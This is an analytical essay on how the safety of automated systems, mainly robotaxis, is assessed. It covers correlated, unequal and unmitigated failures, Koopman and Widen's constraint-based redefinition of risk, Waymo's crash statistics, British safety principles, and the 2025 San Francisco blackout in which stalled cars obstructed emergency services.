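# Correlated, Unequal and Unmitigated Failures in the Safety Assessment of Automated Systems

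## How safety is usually assessed, and what an average leaves out

Safety assessment means judging whether a system's potential to do harm is low enough for people to use it or live alongside it. For automated systems, which make decisions or take actions in place of a person, the judgement usually rests on how often the system fails and how bad each failure is. Engineers combine these two figures for each type of failure, often add up the results, and compare the total with a limit or with the record of the people the system replaces.

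A total of a thousand failures doesn't show whether they happened on one day or over a thousand days, whether they affected everyone equally or mostly a small group, or whether they stopped once the operator learned of them. Any average calculated from that total leaves out the same information.

Much of the vocabulary of safety assessment comes from work on road vehicles, where engineers have defined terms like "hazard" and "risk" in published standards. The same arithmetic applies to software that screens job applicants or matches faces.

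### From harm to safety

The central safety standard for cars is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its vocabulary part, *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the scope to hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami's law school set out the standard's chain of definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

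*Harm* is physical injury to people. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, such as the missing brake force when a car's brake controller occasionally ignores a command to brake. This hazard hurts nobody in a parked car, so the standard defines a *hazardous event* as a hazard combined with an operational situation, such as approaching a crossing with someone on it. *Severity* is an estimate of how badly people could be hurt in that event. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk is *unreasonable* if people would judge it unacceptable in its context, "according to valid societal moral concepts", and *safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk.

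*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the probability in that chain into how often the source of the hazard occurs, how long the system operates where harm is possible, and how likely it is that someone or something can still control the event. Suppose the controller drops one braking command in a million, a car brakes 10,000 times a year, a pedestrian is ahead one time in a hundred, and the driver prevents a collision in nine cases out of ten. Multiplying these gives one collision a year for every 100,000 cars. ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and controllability to assign each hazard one of four "integrity levels", A to D, with D requiring the strictest precautions. Koopman and Widen point out that controllability is an awkward factor for a car with no driver.

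Safety in this sense is relative, because some risk always remains and people argue about how much to tolerate. Not every rule-maker has accepted this. Nolte and colleagues found passages in Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles that require the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Read literally, these passages would keep every such vehicle off the road. Standards also differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. The US military's system-safety standard leaves that decision to a designated authority, while the British defence standard requires developers to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

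According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice list the hazards, analyse each one, and mitigate it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. They then deem the car safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect one another, or to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle.

### Safety without a malfunction, and safety as an argument

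A car can also do harm with nothing broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies: gaps in the specification, where nobody thought of a situation, and limits of the technology, such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition occurs. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A car trained on such data might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. ISO 21448 keeps the older standard's definitions of risk and safety and expands only the list of things that can go wrong.

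UL 4600, an American standard set out in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, alone or in a team such as a platoon. It broadens harm to *loss*, which includes damage to property and the environment and the death of animals as well as human injury. Loss is a more useful term for automated systems in general because it can mean any adverse outcome of their operation, including harm to people who never use them. UL 4600 also moves the focus from individual hazards to the risk of the whole vehicle, and strongly recommends adding the separate risks together.

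The developer then has to make a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. A developer might start from the claim that its taxis are acceptably safe in one city, break that into smaller claims about braking, night driving and remote assistance, and attach test results or road data to each. This format lets others inspect the reasoning. It also gives the developer a good deal of freedom, because under UL 4600 the developer sets the acceptable level of risk in the safety case itself.

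Safety assessments of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), an influential early report by a government-appointed German panel, held that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this criterion *positive risk balance*. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that developers typically express it as a lower fatality rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. A fleet that is safer than the average driver may still be less safe than a sober one, because the average includes people who drive drunk or tired.

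Regulators have adopted much the same test. Nolte and colleagues report that both UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 rules define a risk as unreasonable when the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competent and careful driver. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework built on safety cases, with monitoring once the vehicles are in service. The accompanying treaty regulation is not yet final. A notice of 30 July 2026 from the United Nations (2026) gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation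 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth do.

### Correlated failures

An overall level of risk is a sum, so it may not show when the individual failures happen. For example, a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis would average one stall a day if each taxi stalled in the road once every 1,000 days on average. If the taxis stalled independently, about 37% of days would have no stalls, roughly one day in 275 would have five or more, and a day with ten or more would occur about once in 25,000 years.

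Suppose instead that every stall has one shared cause, such as the failure of a server that all the cars need, and that the server fails on one day in 1,000. All 1,000 cars stop on that day, and none stop on the other 999. The average is still one stall per day, and each car is as reliable as before.

These are *correlated failures*: failures that occur together, or strike the same person, more often than independent failures would. The server is a *common cause*, a single event or shared component that makes several units fail at once. Correlation leaves the expected number of failures alone and changes the spread. With *n* cars, each having a probability *p* of stalling on a given day, the expected daily count is *np* whatever the correlation. Its variance, which measures how far the count swings around that average, is

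*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between the stalls of any two cars. For this fleet the variance is about 1 when *ρ* is zero and about 1,000 when *ρ* is one. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice by comparing two cars, makes the variance eleven times as large.

The spread matters because the harm from one stall depends on how many other cars have stalled. Suppose the operator's crews can clear 50 cars a day. One stalled taxi blocks a lane for about an hour, but a thousand stalled at once would take the crews twenty days to clear, and ambulances and fire engines would have to find a way round in the meantime. An analyst who fixes the severity of "one stalled car" and multiplies it by the number of stalls will badly underestimate the harm when many cars stall together. The harm is greater still if the common cause is itself an emergency.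 Koopman and Widen ask what a fleet would do if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. The emergency services would have little capacity to spare that day.

Bunched failures are not always worse than scattered ones. If each stall harmed only its own passenger, one day of mass stalls in every 1,000 might do about as much harm as a single stall every day. A shared cause also gives engineers a single thing to repair.

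### Unequal losses

Suppose a welfare office uses software to check the claims of 10,000 people, and the software wrongly flags 100 of them as fraudulent, an error rate of 1%. If 50 of those errors fall on a group of 500 people, that group's error rate is 10%. The other 50 errors are spread over 9,500 people, a rate of about 0.5%. Losses are *unequal* when they fall on one group at a higher rate than on others. In this example, the group's error rate is nineteen times that of everyone else.

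If the software replaced clerks who wrongly flagged 2% of everybody, it has cut the errors from 200 to 100, a clear improvement overall. But errors in the group of 500 have risen from 10 to 50, while errors among everyone else have fallen from 190 to 50.

Koopman and Widen make the same point with a hypothetical case in which automation halves total traffic deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. They expect some stakeholders to object even though net harm has fallen. A defender of totals can answer that refusing the technology would sacrifice a larger number of drivers and passengers to protect a smaller number of pedestrians. That answer has force, but it assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was unwilling to assume this. It thought that programming cars to minimise casualties in unavoidable crashes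 could be justified if it reduced the risk "to every single road user in equal measure", since everyone would then have had reason to agree to it beforehand. The pedestrians in the example have no such reason, because more of them die. The commission also ruled that those who generate the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

A gap between groups does not by itself show that the software treats them differently. The groups may differ in *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. If the office ran the 500 people through the software nineteen times as often as everyone else, the error rate per check would be the same for both groups. The 500 would still bear nineteen times the losses per person, but the remedy would be to change how often the office checks people, rather than to make the model more accurate for that group.

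### Unmitigated trends

The remaining pattern is the *unmitigated trend*, a recurring kind of loss that the operator knows of and has not stopped. Imagine two operators that each have 24 incidents of the same kind in a year. One has six a month from January to April, then repairs the fault and has none for the rest of the year. The other has two a month all year, even though it announced a fix in the spring, so it has an unmitigated trend.

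Both operators had 24 incidents over the year. One had all 24 by the end of April, when it looked three times as bad as the other, which had 8. But the first operator then solved its problem, so a forecast for the next year would put it close to zero and the other at about 24 more.

Such a forecast is safer for software than for worn-out parts. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes the random failures of hardware, which engineers can describe with failure rates, from the systematic failures of software. A systematic failure has a definite cause and can recur in the same circumstances until somebody changes the design or another relevant factor. A continuing fault is also evidence about the operator, who presumably promised in its safety case to find and correct problems on the road. The German commission made this a duty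 for manufacturers, who have to keep observing systems they have already delivered and improve them where they reasonably can.

If incidents occur at a steady average of two a month, about one month in seven will have none by chance, so a single quiet month after a software update is weak evidence that the update worked. Three quiet months in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. If the second operator doubled its mileage over the year while its incident count stayed flat, its rate per mile halved. Incidents of "the same kind" may also come from several faults, so the announced fix could have removed one while another went on producing similar incidents.

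The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, already works in a way that suits this pattern. Koopman and Widen say that it looks for a behaviour or design flaw it can link to a series of losses, and that it has not historically asked whether the vehicle as a whole is safer than human drivers.

### What conventional analysis can represent

Ordinary risk analysis can handle all of this. An analyst can list "hundreds of taxis block the streets at once" as a separate hazardous event, with its own probability and a severity that reflects stranded ambulances. ISO 26262 defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements of an item from a single event or root cause. It illustrates a related type with two temperature sensors that check each other. If the readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system detects a fault. If both sensors drift the same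 way, the difference stays small and the system keeps using a wrong temperature. However, the definition covers only parts within one item, normally a vehicle or one of its systems, and not a thousand separate cars on the same network.

The usual format can also cover unequal harm. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias "in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups", and it gets a severity (critical) and a likelihood (occasional) like any other hazard. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends that a credible risk target account for whether vulnerable road users face more of the risk. Nolte and colleagues argue more generally that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than net injury, provided that analysts widen "harm" to include damage to other things people value, such as mobility or compliance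 with the law.

Another school of safety engineering relies less on probabilities. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents the work of Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the organisations around it. Her method identifies states that the system should never enter and turns them into *safety constraints*, which are limits that apply regardless of the total risk. For example, a city might cap the number of stopped taxis in any one district, or forbid any increase in the risk to pedestrians. Dobbe applies the method to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health,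 they could have written constraints to rule out unjustified accusations.

The standards mostly leave it to the analyst to ask who suffered the injuries and when. Koopman and Widen doubt that goodwill is enough, because a company whose main aim is to comply with a standard has an incentive to read its definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest, and counting injuries costs less than tracing who suffered them and when. They propose including patterns of loss in the definition of risk.

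## A proposal to redefine risk for self-driving vehicles

Koopman and Widen kept the usual definition of risk as a combination of a probability and a measure of consequences, but changed both parts. The probability can cover a single loss "or pattern of losses", and "the importance to stakeholders of the associated consequences" replaces severity.

A note to the definition extends it to correlated losses, inequitable losses and losses from a trend that nobody has mitigated. The note also lets the importance of losses rise faster than their number. Conventional calculations treat ten equally delayed fire engines as ten times as bad as one, but under the new definition a city could treat ten delays on one night, or in one neighbourhood, as far worse than that. The city could also treat some outcomes as so grave that their low probability hardly matters.

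*Loss* covers damage to the system itself, property and the environment, and injury or death to animals and people, much as in UL 4600. Koopman and Widen add "negative societal externalities", meaning harm to outsiders, such as a fire crew stuck behind a stopped car. A loss counts no matter who is to blame. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a robotaxi fleet with twice as many rear-end crashes as human-driven cars, each blamed on the driver behind. None of these crashes would count as the fleet's fault, but people would still get hurt, and smoother braking by the robotaxis might prevent it.

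A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. A system is *acceptable* if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". Koopman and Widen advise against calling anything simply "safe", because the constraints must also specify who has to find the system acceptable.

Koopman and Widen also removed the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. In an ordinary car, the driver notices when conditions have become too bad to continue. A driverless car has to do this itself, for example when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast, so they count that task as part of safety.

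### The incidents behind the proposal

Koopman and Widen base their argument on incidents involving robotaxis and driver-assistance systems, many of them in San Francisco in 2023. Some are failures that any definition of risk would cover. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus because its software tracked the front half and ignored the rear. Another hit a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled the car over, dragging the person underneath.

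Other incidents involved no crash. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. An analysis of the vehicle alone can easily miss this interference, because a car that stops when its software can't handle a situation lowers its own risk of a crash, even if it stops in front of a fire engine.

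Of the 74 reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district in the city centre, including one of a collision with a fire engine. Koopman and Widen present this 15% share as a sign of elevated risk in a vulnerable community, though they add that the district is one of the busiest places for emergency response in the United States. If the Tenderloin also accounted for about 15% of the fire department's calls, robotaxis would have interfered no more often per call there than elsewhere. The sample is also small, and 11 reports out of 74 are compatible with a long-run share anywhere between about 8% and 25%. The reports therefore show a concentration of incidents in a small area whose residents depend heavily on the emergency services, but not that robotaxis behaved worse there. Even at a normal rate per call, such incidents could delay help for someone who needs it.

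The clearest trend involves Tesla's driver-assistance system and emergency vehicles. Over time, a US investigation linked at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The system let people use it in conditions it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The eventual recall addressed these problems, which were common to the crashes, rather than one reproducible defect.

Koopman and Widen also mention robotaxis stranded in groups and a child who was hit by a car after getting off a school bus. They acknowledge that human drivers make all of these mistakes. The incidents are therefore evidence about which kinds of loss the standard definitions handle badly, not evidence that automated cars cause them more often than people do.

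### From one total to several constraints

Koopman and Widen want the designer to satisfy a set of limits rather than minimize total harm. These limits can include a positive risk balance, the absence of unreasonable risk, a cap on a particular risk, or a limit on how much of a specified pattern people must tolerate. A design that breaks any limit is unacceptable, however well it does on the others.

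Some constraints are plain rules of behaviour. One example from Koopman and Widen would require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Another would keep robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck, so that stuck vehicles don't accumulate. Koopman and Widen think such rules are more practical than asking a car company to analyse every hazard in a city's traffic and emergency services, which would usually exceed its resources.

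A constraint can also forbid a practice that lowers total harm. Even if a study found that cars which roll through empty junctions without stopping have fewer rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen expect that people would still see the practice as an unreasonable risk, because the manufacturer would have automated a breach of traffic law. Tesla recalled software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In their companion paper, they compare this with how courts treat people. Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a driver who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash.

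That paper calls a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient for acceptable safety, and adds other requirements. Developers should follow the industry's own standards, and their cars should hardly ever drive negligently. Developers should also address each dangerous behaviour separately, since a good overall record doesn't fix a specific fault. They should avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and be open about what goes wrong.

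Comparisons with human drivers can easily mislead. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a fleet can look several times safer than average just by driving on safer roads. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a car's other safety features hide the added risk from its automation. For example, automated cars might have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet only because they all have automatic emergency braking, even though each car is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment, although their cars still did much better than the average US vehicle.

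In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman connects the constraint approach with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for looking for a solution that meets every requirement rather than the best score on one measure. For example, extra air won't help people shut in a sealed room without water. One of Koopman's constraints is that robotaxis should not add to deaths across the whole transport system by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains or by increasing the total distance driven. A reader replied that some of the extra trips would be ones people could not otherwise have made, and that society would have to weigh their value against the added risk. Koopman's framework allows for this judgement when stakeholders set the threshold, but includes no method for making it.

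### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

*Risk transfer* happens when total harm falls but harm to an identifiable group rises. The group might be pedestrians, road workers, children or people with darker skin. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's remark that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

The proposal's hypothetical, in which automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, includes no figures. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, 7,000 of them pedestrians. Design A halves the total but doubles the pedestrian deaths. Design B drives more cautiously around pedestrians, which keeps their deaths at 7,000 but makes everyone else somewhat worse off.

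| | Today | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths | 7,000 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| Other deaths | 33,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 |
| All deaths | 40,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Pedestrian share | 17.5% | 70% | 23% |

Someone minimising total deaths would choose A. A constraint against raising any group's risk rules out A and leaves B, which has 10,000 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the benefits of automation and "possibly even net safety".

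They object to design A partly because they expect the public to reject a technology that visibly kills more of the people least able to protect themselves, and they think the industry will lose the public's trust if it replies with statistics. That may well be true, but an unpopular policy can still be right. Their moral argument is that pedestrians would bear added risk for a benefit that goes mostly to others. In a similar example, Koopman supposes that affluent passengers face no risk in robotaxis while poorer people on foot face three times as much as before. From a baseline of 7,522 US pedestrian deaths in 2022, that would mean about 22,600 pedestrian deaths, still far below the roughly 40,000 total US road deaths each year. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles (2020) similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even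 if the total falls.

Koopman and Widen apply the same thinking to individual crashes. They suggest that once a collision looks unavoidable, the software should not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a single pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule probably won't minimise deaths, but they regard it as defensible and fairly easy to program while people disagree about what would be better.

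### The case for the lower total

A defender of net risk would choose design A over both today's roads and design B. Compared with today, A saves 27,000 people in and on vehicles each year, but 7,000 more pedestrians die. A critic using a weighted count would prefer today's roads only if one pedestrian's death counted as nearly four times as bad as anyone else's. Koopman rejects the weighting because, whatever the weights, a single score lets a large gain for one group override the objections of another. But a constraint also imposes a trade-off, even if nobody states it. Under B, 17,000 more people die in and on vehicles than under A, and their families could fairly ask why those deaths counted for less.

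Most people are pedestrians at some times and passengers at others. In design A, the risk from walking doubles while the other risks fall by 82%. This lowers a person's total risk of dying on the road if walking accounted for less than about 45% of it originally. For the average person in the example, walking accounted for 17.5%, and total risk halves. If people had to choose without knowing how much they would walk, most might reasonably pick A. Those who end up worse off are mainly people who walk a great deal and seldom travel by car. They may be poor, or too young or too old to drive, so the argument for A is weakest for the groups that Koopman and Widen are most concerned about.

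Delay strengthens the case for judging designs by total deaths. Suppose engineers could remove the extra pedestrian deaths from design A with two more years of work. Waiting would spare 14,000 pedestrians, but 54,000 other people whom A would have saved would die. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled the choice between introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier start could prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen say the report popularised the idea of deploying cars once they are 10% better than human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, still cites this work on its safety page to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

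The argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Koopman and Widen object that deaths are too rare for early data to establish this. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming only one to three million miles. A fleet with a good record could also suffer a cluster of severe crashes after one faulty software update. If the forecast that the cars will be safer is wrong, today's road users will have borne extra risk for a benefit that may never arrive. Instead of delaying the whole service, an operator could begin on roads with few pedestrians, or fix a known fault at reasonable cost while the service continues.

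Another objection is that the constraints are vague. Koopman's rule on risk transfer forbids a "substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic", but he does not say how large a substantive increase is, and one could identify an almost endless number of groups. If an analyst tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the cars have not changed the risk to any of them. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. A pedestrians' association might demand a delay that blind people, who can't drive and would gain most from robotaxis, would strongly oppose. If each group has a constraint and a system must meet every constraint, either group can block the system.

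Koopman answers that stakeholders should have a say in the thresholds and that "good enough" is enough once a system meets them. This doesn't settle what happens when stakeholders disagree. The established definition has the same gap, since it judges which risks are unreasonable by "valid societal moral concepts" without saying who decides what those are. The new definitions at least require a developer to list the people affected, which makes it easier for others to notice who is missing.

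### Waymo's crashes by type of road user

Waymo's record partly tests whether automated driving is shifting risk in this way. On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced results for the miles its vehicles had driven without a human driver up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area, a total of 271.3 million according to its safety page. Waymo compares the number of crashes that injured anyone with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

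| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo marks all three reductions as statistically significant. The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation, a standard method for small counts of rare events, and not from Waymo. They do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

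There is no matching figure for people inside the cars, because Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. The nearest substitute is how often an airbag deploys in the Waymo vehicle. This happened 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven vehicles, a reduction of 95%. Airbag deployments are a rough guide to occupants' injuries, since airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

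On these figures everyone gained, and by similar proportions. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% of those expected with human drivers, whereas in design A the pedestrian share of deaths quadrupled. Rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, improved least among the main types, falling by 48%, from 169 to 88, so the people in those vehicles gained less than pedestrians did.

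Waymo chose the benchmark, which affects the result. Its researchers used police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 rather than 93, and the reduction would still be 89%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows an improvement over actual traffic, not over careful drivers. Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers describing the methods, and the company publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculation.

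Deaths are harder to assess. At the US average of one per 74 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in between three and four deaths over Waymo's distance. If 17.5% of the victims were pedestrians, as in the worked example, the expected number of pedestrian deaths would be about 0.6. Doubling the risk would raise that to only 1.3, and the fleet would still have more than a one in four chance of killing no pedestrians. City streets differ from the national average, but not enough to make the comparison informative. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths.

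The figures also divide people only by how they were travelling. Risk could fall for pedestrians as a whole while rising for children or wheelchair users, and the published comparison would not show it. The comparison also leaves out most of the incidents in the Tenderloin, because it counts only crashes, and a robotaxi can block a fire engine without touching anything. Waymo does publish the locations of its crashes and the miles it drives in each small area of a city, so an outside researcher could at least compare crash rates between rich and poor districts.

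### British policy on who bears the risk

Great Britain has taken steps towards limiting risk transfer in its rules. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), which advise on law reform, recommended new laws for automated vehicles in a joint report. Koopman and Widen report that its fourth chapter recommended avoiding transfers of risk onto vulnerable groups. The commissions also consulted on three possible standards of overall safety: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Opinion was divided, so they recommended that a minister publish the standard.

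Parliament took up that recommendation in the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without. Both aims concern overall performance, and Design A, with half as many deaths, would easily meet the second.

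The distribution of risk therefore depends on the principles, which ministers published in draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The sixth of the ten principles is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh asks for safe interaction with those most at risk in a collision, and the eighth for safe interaction with the emergency services.

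The word "disproportionate" is open to interpretation. Doubling pedestrian deaths while other deaths fall by 82% would surely be disproportionate, but a 5% rise in pedestrian deaths might not be. Elsewhere in the paper, the department takes the stricter position that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The principles would also not work as hard limits in Koopman and Widen's sense, because the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and can weigh one against another.

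The draft also sets no numerical target. The department explains that British trials will for some time be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, and that crash figures are available only after authorisation. It proposes to test behaviour instead, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards. Data on particular groups will be even scarcer, so a minister applying the sixth principle will at first have to rely mostly on tests and simulations. The transport secretary must also report every year on how the vehicles perform in use, and these reports could show a shift in risk between groups if they give separate figures for each group.

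Many respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted such figures. In the department's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question supported a principle on equality and fairness. Several asked for incident data broken down by type of road user, and some asked for records of victims' age, disability and other legally protected characteristics. The 10% who disagreed argued that the coming UN regulation already dealt with fairness, that fairness was unrelated to road safety, or that the principles should simply protect every citizen. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026.

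No safety standard appears to have adopted Koopman and Widen's definitions. They had suggested UL 4600 as a suitable place for the definitions, while accepting that ISO 26262 might keep narrower terms. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) still presented them as his own collected definitions and contrasted them with the car industry's "absence of unreasonable risk". The new UN regulation keeps the industry's test by requiring manufacturers to show that their driving systems are free from unreasonable risk.

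## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Waymo's crash figures exclude cars that block a street without hitting anything. On the evening of 20 December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets across San Francisco after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic signals went dark. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Waymo and the city of San Francisco have published detailed accounts of the blackout. The sources for Wuhan are a short police statement and a good deal of press coverage.

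### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote-assistance worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the event, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that license robotaxis. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions with dark signals waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service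 at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day wherever the power was back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. This happened in at least 63 cases, according to a summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026 by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The summary also mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling, but that figure must refer to stops, which averaged about two per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more.

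Waymo did not release these counts at first. At a commission conference on 9 January, its representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the totals three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would add more.

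*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency also filed the comments on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven cases, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stalled Waymo caused a 40-minute delay for an ambulance on its way to a call. Waymo cars also got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

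Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that her responders were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

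SFMTA thinks its figures are too low, because crews put their work ahead of record-keeping. It also accepts that it can't easily separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The filing doesn't record what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance.

### How requests for help become a queue

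An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog could have formed. Suppose a company's remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 20 arrive each minute, so cars get an answer almost at once. A blackout then raises the number to 100 a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and the staff need 15 minutes to clear them before they can answer a new one.

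If *a* requests arrive each minute, the staff clear *c*, and the surge has lasted *t* minutes, the wait for a new request is

(*a*/*c* − 1) × *t*.

The wait depends only on the ratio of requests to staff capacity, so hiring in step with the fleet does not shorten it. If the company doubles both its cars and its staff, a new request still waits 15 minutes, but 1,200 requests are waiting instead of 600. Doubling only the staff would cut the wait to two and a half minutes, and so would halving the number of requests.

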